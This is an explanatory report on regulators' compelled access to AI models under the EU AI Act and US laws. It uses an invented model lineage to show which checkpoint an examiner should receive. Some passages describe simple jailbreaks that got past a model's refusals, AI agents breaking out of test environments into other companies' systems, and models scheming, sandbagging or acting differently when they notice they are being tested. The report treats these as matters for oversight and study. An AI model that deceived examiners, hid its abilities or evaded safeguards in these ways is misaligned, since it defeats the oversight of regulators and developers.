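# Objections to Mandated Access for Examining AI Models: Cost, Definitions, Misuse and Leaked Findings

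## Raw models, examiners and the rules that now require access

Mandated access means that the law requires a developer, the company that trains an AI model ("provider" in European Union law), to let outsiders examine the model. The examiner may be a regulator, an expert the regulator appoints, an auditor or a research group. Examiners often ask for a raw model, meaning any version without the released product's safeguards, because those safeguards make it harder to find out what the model can do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to compel such access, including access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Developers and other critics object that this access costs too much, that nobody can say which version is the original, that examiners may misuse what they receive, and that leaked findings do unfair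 damage.

### How a developer makes a model

A model is the latest in a series of versions, each made by training an earlier one further. Training starts from random weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and code through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment of text slightly better. The model learns most of what it will ever know about chemistry or network security at this stage. The result, called the base model, does little except continue text. When asked how to break into a certain type of server, it may write an answer, five more questions in the style of an exam paper, or a forum argument. It may still have the knowledge when it doesn't answer, but getting it out takes skill.

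During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint preserves the model as it was at one moment, and engineers can reload it, test it, or train it further in a new direction. Engineers often train in several directions, and abandon some of them, so the checkpoints form a branching tree called the model's lineage.

Next comes instruction training, in which the developer trains the base model on sample requests paired with good responses until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. This adds little knowledge but makes what the weights already contain far easier for customers and examiners to retrieve.

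In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them (for example, by human preference or by automatically checking whether a program runs), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of recent models' skill at long tasks comes from this stage, including tasks that worry examiners, such as finding a software flaw and exploiting it over many steps. An examiner who received only the base model would miss some of that skill, so the rawest version is not necessarily the most dangerous.

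Safety training uses examples and scores to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can blend it with instruction training and reinforcement learning, so a finished model that follows instructions but never learned to refuse harmful ones may not exist unless someone makes it on purpose. Such a version is called a helpful-only model.

The released product adds further layers around the weights: standing instructions, classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs), query limits and account monitoring. The model and these layers together make up the production system. In that system, the model may refuse the question about the server, or a classifier may block the question before it reaches the model. The developer can switch off a classifier without changing the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights themselves, so an examiner who wants to test the model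 without them needs a different version. There is also disagreement about which version a law should mean by the "original".

### Why examiners ask for raw versions

If an examiner sends a production system 200 requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses them all, the refusals don't show whether the underlying model could carry out the attack. This matters because safeguards fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get past a refusal. Thieves may copy the weights without the filters, and anyone who can train the model a little further may remove its refusals.

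A small example comes from the US government's testing programme, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's earlier work with the developer Anthropic found simple ways past its model's safeguards, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both, but anyone who had relied on the model's refusals before then would have underestimated what a determined user could get from it.

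In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what examiners gain from better access. They argue that examiners who can test only the commercial product cannot evaluate it reliably, because guardrails can hide its full capability and query limits can keep the sample too small for sound statistics. They worry most about false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. They also expect better access to reduce false positives, because examiners with more time and context can rerun a suspicious test before raising an alarm. This should interest developers, who have the most to lose from a false alarm.

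A test of a helpful-only model estimates the most that a user could extract if every safeguard failed. It doesn't measure how often the safeguards do fail, so the examiner must also test the production system and compare the results. The model's written reasoning can help an examiner tell a refusal, or a poor effort, from a real inability, as Charnock and colleagues point out. These points support access to raw versions alongside the product, but critics are right that a raw model's answers should not be treated as if customers received them.

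### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How raw the version is and how deeply the examiner may look into it are separate choices. Researchers usually sort the depth of access into three levels. The definitions below come from Charnock and colleagues, who build on earlier work.

With black-box access, the examiner sends inputs and sees the model's outputs, and sometimes its written reasoning, but not its internals. In a typical test, the examiner gives a helpful-only model a set of hacking exercises with the classifiers off and counts how many it solves. The weakness of this method is that it can cover only a small fraction of possible inputs, and the result depends heavily on the examiner's skill at prompting.

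Grey-box access lets an examiner see some of a model's internal values. The most useful may be the log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text. If a model gives a certain forbidden instruction once in 10,000 tries, an examiner who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the examiner can feed in the forbidden text fragment by fragment and multiply the probabilities to find how likely that exact wording is, without having to sample it. The model could also give the same instruction in other words, so this figure is a lower bound on the chance that it gives the instruction at all. Charnock and colleagues also count as grey-box the ability to train the model further on the examiner's own data, which can bring out harmful abilities that prompting does not reveal.

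White-box access exposes the whole model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how the result would change if any internal value changed slightly). An examiner can use this access to test whether a failure is genuine. The examiner records the activations while the model gives true answers and while it gives false ones on instruction, and trains a simple detector to tell the two apart. The detector then runs while the model fails an exercise such as breaking into a network. If it flags the failed attempt, the model may be underperforming deliberately. Such detectors can misfire, so a positive result only justifies further investigation.

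This scheme correctly lists helpful-only models and intermediate checkpoints under black-box access, because the version of a model and the depth of access to it are separate. An examiner may be limited to querying a very raw model, or may be able to study every activation of the finished one. A law that requires "full access" without specifying the version, or access to "the raw model" without specifying the depth, leaves one of the two undefined.

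Deeper access also increases the risk to the developer. An outsider with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and white-box access brings the examiner closer to reconstructing parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal precautions can contain most of this risk, for instance by keeping the weights on the developer's own servers while examiners work through a controlled interface.

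They combine depth with information about the model and time to test it in three access levels, which run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels are their interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook whose signatories agree to give outside examiners "appropriate" access. The Code is vague about what "appropriate" means, but it sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Practice has fallen well short of that. The outside examiners of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

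### Audits, agreements and compelled access

Examiners come by their access under quite different arrangements, and an argument against one of them often fails against another.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 concerns compelled audits of a developer's practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes, independently of the bill, what this kind of audit can involve. Outside auditors would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against the relevant standards. The evidence may include governance records, staff interviews, and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Auditors would examine the model itself only as far as the audit's scope and intended level of confidence require. The audit would cover the whole company because a model can do harm even if it is never sold, for example when the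 developer uses it internally or fails to guard the weights.

An auditor could therefore find fault with how a company approves a release without ever querying a helpful-only model. The concern that examiners will misuse raw models applies far less to this type of law than to one that requires access to the model, but the objection about cost applies to both.

Voluntary access depends on agreements that either side can decline. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI unreleased models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the centre, which had by then completed more than 40 assessments. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes provide versions with reduced guardrails so that the centre can probe for national security risks. Developers therefore already share fairly raw models when they trust the recipient and have agreed the terms.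 CAISI had no permanent basis in law at the time and could not have compelled them to share their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. It was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original version of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted who could use it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access in late May, but that months of wrangling over its type and scope followed, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to a person familiar with the matter, the British institute didn't either. The pledges of employee-level access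 that developers made later in 2026 are also voluntary.

### Article 92 and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act covers compelled access to the model itself. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes, and its enforcement powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds after consulting the AI Board. The first is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information already obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it does not depend on an earlier request for information having fallen short.

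A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before making a request, the office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions only access through APIs (the interfaces by which one program queries another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July and entered into force on 10 August. For each request, the Commission must issue a decision specifying the means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may add minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which prevent a developer from complying by offering a connection too slow to be useful.

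The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It may include APIs, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the state of the system while the examiner interacts with it. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and could go further, since the wording is "may include but is not limited to". These terms allow every level of access up to and including white-box.

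The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A strict limit on queries would clearly be such a constraint. A model that refuses every question the examiner needs to ask would arguably be one too, and in that case the Commission could demand a helpful-only version. But the regulation does not mention helpful-only models, base models or checkpoints, and a developer could reply that its duty covers the model it has and does not require it to build another.

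The provision on logging is likely to cause the most friction. The European Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is meant to keep the developer from reading the test questions, which would let it prepare the model for them or learn what the regulator suspects. But a developer would also use logs to notice improper activity by an examiner, or by an intruder using an examiner's account. The provision does not require the Commission to keep a substitute record.

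The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel, or by a procedure under the EU's financial rules. In judging independence it must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a developer;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
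- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other, over at least the previous 12 months.

These are factors to weigh. None of them disqualifies an expert automatically, which may be unavoidable in a field where many of the people able to test advanced models have at some point worked for the companies that make them. Every expert must declare interests, accept a duty of confidentiality, and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment, and the Commission must assess those protocols before it appoints anyone. The developer may object in writing that an expert fails the legal criteria. The objection can lead the Commission to end the appointment if it proves the failure "manifestly and unequivocally", a demanding standard. (The clause on termination cites the wrong paragraph for the right to object, a slip that a lawyer will no doubt use one day.)

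Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101(1)(d) puts refusal under the same 3% maximum as the other infringements.

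Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose it. A request for access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

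### What the Commission had done by December 2026

There is no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 by early December 2026. It had used Article 91, the power to request information, at least twice. Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as a representative for developers under the Act, dates the first round to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

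On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, telling reporters in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. She complained that the companies' incident reports had not given Brussels an overall view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The compliance ground of Article 92 requires insufficient information, so her complaint may be groundwork for an evaluation, though she announced none.

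Others want the Commission to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Limited capacity may partly explain the slow start. Christoph described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. The Commission is working on its own secure test environments, according to the German trade report *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

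The AI Office is also still asking basic questions about method. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, of 27 November 2026, invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work with employee-like access over an extended period. The office wanted to know what access would be appropriate, what examiners should be free to publish, and on what grounds a developer might redact a report. The legal power is therefore in place, but much of the practice that would answer the objections to it is still unsettled.

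### The objections

Put as strongly as one sentence allows, the objections are these.

- Cost: developers object that every extra version, secure connection and supervising engineer takes scarce staff away from building and protecting the model, and that weeks of examination can hold up a release. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that the strain on staff is real, and Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that government review must not become a bottleneck.
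- Definition: developers and other critics of a mandate object that a law cannot fairly punish a company for withholding "the original" when training leaves a tree of checkpoints and no point on it has an obvious claim to the name.
- Misuse: developers and security-minded critics object that a model without refusals is the very thing the safeguards exist to keep out of the wrong hands, and that each new examiner is another pair of hands. Charnock and colleagues give the case of a malicious examiner who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, which they regard as extreme.
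- Leaked findings: developers object that an alarming transcript from a version no customer can use will damage the company as badly as one from its product, and that no later correction will undo it.

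## Defining which version of a model must be produced

The "original" AI model could mean the earliest version that works, the version with the fewest restrictions, the version that engineers turned into the released product, or the product itself. Each of these is a different checkpoint. A company that risks a fine for withholding "the original model" can fairly complain that it doesn't know which one to hand over, and a regulator who receives the wrong checkpoint may not realise.

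Borrowing a definition from elsewhere in AI law makes it harder to specify which version of a model must be produced. Existing laws define a "model" mainly to settle which companies and products they regulate, while an access rule must identify which saved files an engineer has to load for the examiner. A definition that works well for the first purpose can give absurd results for the second.

### An example lineage

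Suppose a developer trains a model called Larch. Laws often measure training in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that computers perform. Larch's figures are invented and deliberately close to the legal thresholds.

Pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and produces Larch Base. A short course of instruction training turns Base into Larch Instruct. Halfway through the reinforcement learning that follows, the engineers save a checkpoint, Larch Midpoint. A small team trains a copy of Midpoint to answer every request in full, which produces Larch Helpful, a helpful-only side branch. The main line continues through the second half of reinforcement learning, now mixed with safety training, and ends in Larch Release, which customers reach through a production system. Finally, the developer makes a cheaper product, Larch Mini, by distillation, in which a small new model learns to imitate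 a larger one's answers.

| Version | How the developer made it | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pre-training | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Instruct | Base plus instruction training | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Midpoint | Instruct plus half the reinforcement learning | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Helpful | Side branch from Midpoint, without refusals | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Release | Midpoint plus the other half, with safety training | 11.6 × 10²⁵ |
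| Production system | Release inside its filters and monitoring | 11.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Mini | New small model trained on Release's answers | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |

### What an examiner would learn from each version

Larch Base contains what the model learned from its training text, with no refusals to hide it. If the developer claims to have filtered out papers on dangerous viruses, Base is the version to check. But it is a poor guide to what the finished product can do. Because Base has not had reinforcement learning, it might fail to break into a test network that Release gets into easily, and a regulator who had examined only Base would then pass a dangerous product as safe.

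Larch Instruct is much easier to question, and safety training hasn't yet taught it to refuse. But it has had none of the reinforcement learning, which took 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computation used to train Release.

Midpoint is useful mainly in comparison with the checkpoints saved before and after it. An examiner who tests a series of checkpoints can see a behaviour appear, grow or vanish during training. Midpoint is an unfinished model that no customer will ever use, and a long training run may produce hundreds like it.

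Testing Larch Helpful for dangerous abilities could underestimate what Release can do. Helpful seems well suited to these tests because it has no refusals to hide such abilities, but it branched off from the main line at Midpoint and missed the second half of reinforcement learning. Suppose Helpful solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises, and Release would solve 55 if someone removed its refusals. An examiner who took Helpful's score as the upper limit would be 15 exercises too low.

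Larch Helpful might also never have existed. Some developers do make such versions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists helpful-only variants, pre-release checkpoints and internal state-of-the-art models among those that outside examiners have already tested. If a developer has no helpful-only version, a rule that demands one forces the company to build a new and more dangerous model just for an outsider to examine. This would take little extra computing, since Helpful took about 10²⁴ operations on top of Midpoint, less than 1% of what went into Release. The better objection is that there is no single correct way to build it. Engineers could start from Midpoint and leave the refusals out, or start from Release and train the refusals away, and the two resulting models would differ in skill.

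A drafter can avoid some of this by letting the examiner do the extra training on Release. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model can do after some enhancement rather than as received. Thieves or employees may modify the model. Even if nobody can, it's hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting will achieve. An examiner may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Further training by the examiner helps with all three, and nobody has to keep a permanent helpful-only version. But it still produces a model without refusals for as long as the test lasts, so the objection to compelled creation is weaker but still applies.

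Larch Release is the set of weights a thief would take. Testing it shows how firm its trained refusals are, and testing the production system shows how well those refusals work together with the filters. Either test can miss some of what the model is able to do. The developer may also change an instruction or a classifier in the production system overnight, and a second examiner then can't repeat the first one's test. Charnock and colleagues therefore want examiners to keep access to the same model after an update replaces it.

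Larch Mini may end up with the most users, since it costs less to run. If Mini can give useful help with an attack, Release very probably can too, but if Mini can't, the examiner has learned almost nothing about Release.

The right version depends on what the examiner wants to find out, so a statute that specifies one version for every purpose will often specify the wrong one.

### What current laws mean by a model

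The fullest official attempt at a definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission concedes the critics' main point, writing that distillation, merging of weights and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) make it difficult to "clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". It therefore defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, and everything the developer does with the result afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Work that others do on the developer's behalf also counts, so a side branch made by a contractor is still part of that model.

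On this reading, Base, Instruct, Midpoint, Helpful and Release are all one model. The guidelines adopted this reading only after the consultation draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that draft with the final text, reports that a developer's own later training can no longer produce a new model, and that the computing threshold for new models now applies only to other companies.

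The Commission wrote this definition to decide how long a developer's duties last, but it could also affect access. Under Regulation 2026/1755, a developer must let the European Commission access "all the elements" of the model concerned that an evaluation needs. If "the model" means everything since pre-training began, Midpoint and Helpful are arguably elements of Larch, and the Commission could ask for them by name. The developer could reply that Helpful never reached the market, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. The Commission could answer that Helpful is a stage in the life of Larch, which did reach the market. Neither argument is obviously right. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

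A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For Larch Release, a third is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model in the systemic-risk class is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twelfth of the threshold for a company that knows or can estimate Larch's figure.

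The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission set the one-third limit high so that most companies that adapt a model would escape the duties. That may be sensible industrial policy, but it makes the limit a weak guide to danger. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions fine-tuning openly available models with modest data and far less than a third of the original computing, and quickly changing what the models could do. Training away Larch's refusals might take an outside company 10²⁴ operations, which is far below both limits.

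The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a usable definition. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that evaluation is integral throughout the model lifecycle. For monitoring after release, they also agree to give outside examiners the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. In the example, the first is Release and the second is presumably Helpful, although a careful examiner would question whether a version branched at Midpoint corresponds to Release. Signatories don't have to build a version that doesn't already exist, which gives a developer that doesn't want to share one a reason not to make it.

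American laws start with a numerical threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* groups California's SB 53 with the earlier bill SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act because all three apply only to large developers of the most advanced models. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Larch Release exceeds the threshold, but Larch Base does not.

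SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and it doesn't give examiners access to any version of a model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a developer must post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. The statute applies the same duty to a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, so a developer can't avoid the report just by calling a release an update.

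The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and had spent more than $5 million on computing to do so. New York later amended the Act, so the 2025 wording is useful here mainly as an example for other drafters.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, tried to cover versions derived from a model as well as the model itself. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model. In the final bill, "derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning beyond that amount could create a new covered model. The figure is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, close to the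 third that the European Commission later chose. The bill would have counted a copy of Release with its refusals trained away as a derivative. It would probably have missed Mini, because Mini is a new set of weights, not a copy.

### How a developer could exploit the wording

A developer could try to avoid scrutiny by calling Larch Release a "research preview", or by presenting a much stronger successor as a minor update. The first is hard to do in the EU, where a model reaches the market when a company first supplies it for use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. According to the Commission's FAQ, using a model only inside the company can also count, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others. The second is more likely to work, because the guidelines treat everything built on one pre-training run as the same model. An "update" built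 on Larch's pre-training run is therefore not a new model, however large the improvement.

The Commission softens this by requiring developers to assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions, though someone still has to decide which decisions are key. How an update is labelled can also affect how deeply it is examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lightest of their three access levels might suit a minor update. This is reasonable, but it gives developers a motive to describe every update as minor. The Code has a similar weakness because it exempts models from outside evaluation if they are "similarly safe" to one already assessed. The entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes comparable benchmark performance as part of that test, but two versions of Larch could have the same benchmark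 scores and differ greatly in what they refuse.

Tying the duty to changes that an outsider can check would deal with the problem of labels. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that might justify a new test: new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialised field, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or a new service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The institute also wants to test again when outsiders discover a new way to draw out abilities or get past safeguards, which can happen without any change to the model. It starts with automated tests that take a few days and goes deeper only if they turn up something surprising. This approach suits updates well because testing a minor one would place little burden on the developer, while a large one would be visible in the scores.

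Computing thresholds allow another kind of evasion. The developer of Larch could escape SB 53 by stopping training at Midpoint, after 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and selling that version. It would give up about 15% of the training and some of the skill that customers pay for, so few frontier companies would find this attractive. If a law counted each training run separately, the developer could finish training and still stay below 10²⁶ by reporting 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for everything afterwards. SB 53 prevents this by adding the stages together. The European Commission also adds them, but it leaves out several items, including failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that grade answers. Its guidelines allow estimates with an error margin of 30%.

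These details matter for distilled models such as Mini. Training Mini takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating the private set of answers it learns from takes another 2 × 10²⁴. Both count in the EU, including the operations spent on answers the developer threw away. The operations that trained Release do not count, because the guidelines exclude the parent model's computing. Mini's total of 8 × 10²⁴ is below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but with an error of 30% the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. It is also unclear whether Mini is a separate model. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and it excludes the parent's computing whether or not the parent "coincides" with the model in question.

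The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. SB 53 doesn't cover Mini under its threshold, but the 2025 text of the RAISE Act probably would have. The Commission's worked examples assume chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, Mini's training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $6.7 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is over the Act's $5 million threshold. A test based on cost has its own weakness, since prices fall and the same training may cost $4 million a year or two later.

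The remaining method is for the developer to wait until training is over and offer only the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the most developed case that this is too late. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. To escape detection in the final checkpoint, a scheming model would have to be good at judging when to misbehave, so that it does nothing flagrant while the developer can effectively oversee it. Its reasoning would also have to be too opaque for examiners to work out how it would behave in other circumstances.

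The training run matters because an earlier checkpoint may fail one of these conditions. At Midpoint, for example, Larch might write in its reasoning that it is giving answers the grader will reward so that training won't change its goals. By Release, it might no longer write this, either because training removed the tendency or because training removed only the habit of writing it down. An examiner who has only Release wouldn't know that Larch had ever written it, and so wouldn't know to investigate why it stopped.

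Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of a model noticing it was being tested rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers suppressed that awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. The figures come from different models, so they don't show how longer training changes a single model. But the findings suggest that a finished model's good behaviour in a test can be partly a response to being tested.

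Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than at the end, and it accepts that a model could scheme undetected throughout. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so there is no established way to test for one, even with perfect access. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself, which a developer may reasonably take into account. Its argument justifies keeping intermediate checkpoints and trying out tests on them, but it doesn't yet support requiring developers to hand over every one.

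Even a full set of checkpoints from the main line of training could mislead. When engineers see a bad behaviour, they often go back to an earlier checkpoint, change something and train again along a new branch. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the surviving branch is the one that looked best to the engineers. Apollo therefore proposes that developers also share a record of what they saw at each branch point and what they did about it. It considers this record, redacted if necessary, much easier to share than training data. For a first trial of sharing data, it suggests choosing two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs markedly and sharing only the training data used between them. A request drafted this way would specify precisely which versions it covered without needing the word "original".

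### Three drafts applied to the example

A mandate could use any of three short rules to define which models a developer must produce. The first is based on a computing threshold and covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is based on training stage and covers the base model and a version that follows instructions but hasn't learned to refuse. The third covers any version that the developer's staff can use. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission request employee-level access. In the table, each checkpoint counts as a separate model.

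| Version | Over 10²⁶ operations | Named stage | Any version staff can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | Yes | Yes, if kept |
| Instruct | No | Fits the wording | Yes, if kept |
| Midpoint | No | Fits the wording | Yes, if kept |
| Helpful | No | Yes | Yes, if made |
| Release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mini | No | No | Yes |

The threshold rule covers only Release, both in and out of its production system. Helpful falls 10²⁴ operations short of the threshold, so the examiner gets the version that refuses requests and not the one made without refusals. The European approach of treating everything after the start of pre-training as one model would fix most of this, because it would cover Base, Instruct, Midpoint and Helpful along with Release. Whether it would cover Mini is doubtful. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers an access law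 applies to, but it doesn't determine which checkpoint the examiner should load.

The named-stage rule would let a developer comply by handing over a weak model, although it looks more precise. Instruct, Midpoint and Helpful all follow instructions and haven't learned to refuse, so the developer could choose Instruct, the weakest of the three. (Passing off one model as another is a separate problem, of verification.) To prevent this, the rule could require the version to match the released model's skill. Both would attempt a set of harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as repairing faulty software, and the version without refusals would have to score within a few points of Release. Helpful might fail that test, since it left the main line early. The developer would then have to make a better one, and the rule should state that it can require this and who chooses the method.

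The staff rule covers the most versions, and a developer can't easily evade it by renaming one, because it applies to any version employees can load. But it depends on which versions the developer creates and keeps. A company could delete Midpoint the day after training ends, decide never to make Helpful, or restrict a sensitive version to so few people that it disputes whether "staff" can use it. The rule is also worryingly broad for an honest developer. Taken literally, it covers every abandoned experiment still on the company's disks, most of which would be useless to an examiner.

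Honest developers have the strongest case against vague wording. They can't tell in advance which checkpoints to store, which branches to document or how much secret material an examiner may ask for, and their lawyers will advise them to prepare for the widest reading. This kind of uncertainty already exists outside access rules. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the European guidelines don't specify what counts as a "significant change" to a model, and it advises companies to consider their own cases carefully. The Commission says that it will assess each case individually. Vague wording does less harm to a company that wants to avoid examination, because it can dispute an unclear duty in court.

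Precise definitions have equally real drawbacks. If a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or names a stage of training, a developer can plan around it. Training methods also change faster than statutes. A law that had defined the dangerous version as the base model, on the view that pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's ability, would today miss much of the skill that reinforcement learning adds.

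The two objections are easier to meet if the statute gives the regulator a broad power over every version descended from the same pre-training run, including distilled models, but limits each request to what its purpose requires. A request can then name Larch Release and Larch Midpoint. The EU's procedure already allows this, since it requires the Commission to specify the components it wants. The developer then knows what to produce, and can challenge a request it considers excessive without challenging the whole law.

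Developers would still be uncertain about what they must keep before any request arrives. A precise rule does less harm here. A law could require them to store the base model, every released version, checkpoints at fixed intervals during later training, and any side branch that more than a handful of employees used, each with a date and a record of the version it came from. To evade this rule, a developer would have to delete files or falsify records, which is much easier to prove than a wrong opinion about which model was the original.

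## Checking that the right version was handed over

An examiner who asks for Larch Release may get only a connection to a machine and the developer's assurance that Larch Release is running on it. Larch Instruct could be answering through the same connection, and a few ordinary answers might not reveal the difference. A developer might swap the two on purpose to make its model look safer than it is, but an engineer can also load the wrong file by mistake.

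### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

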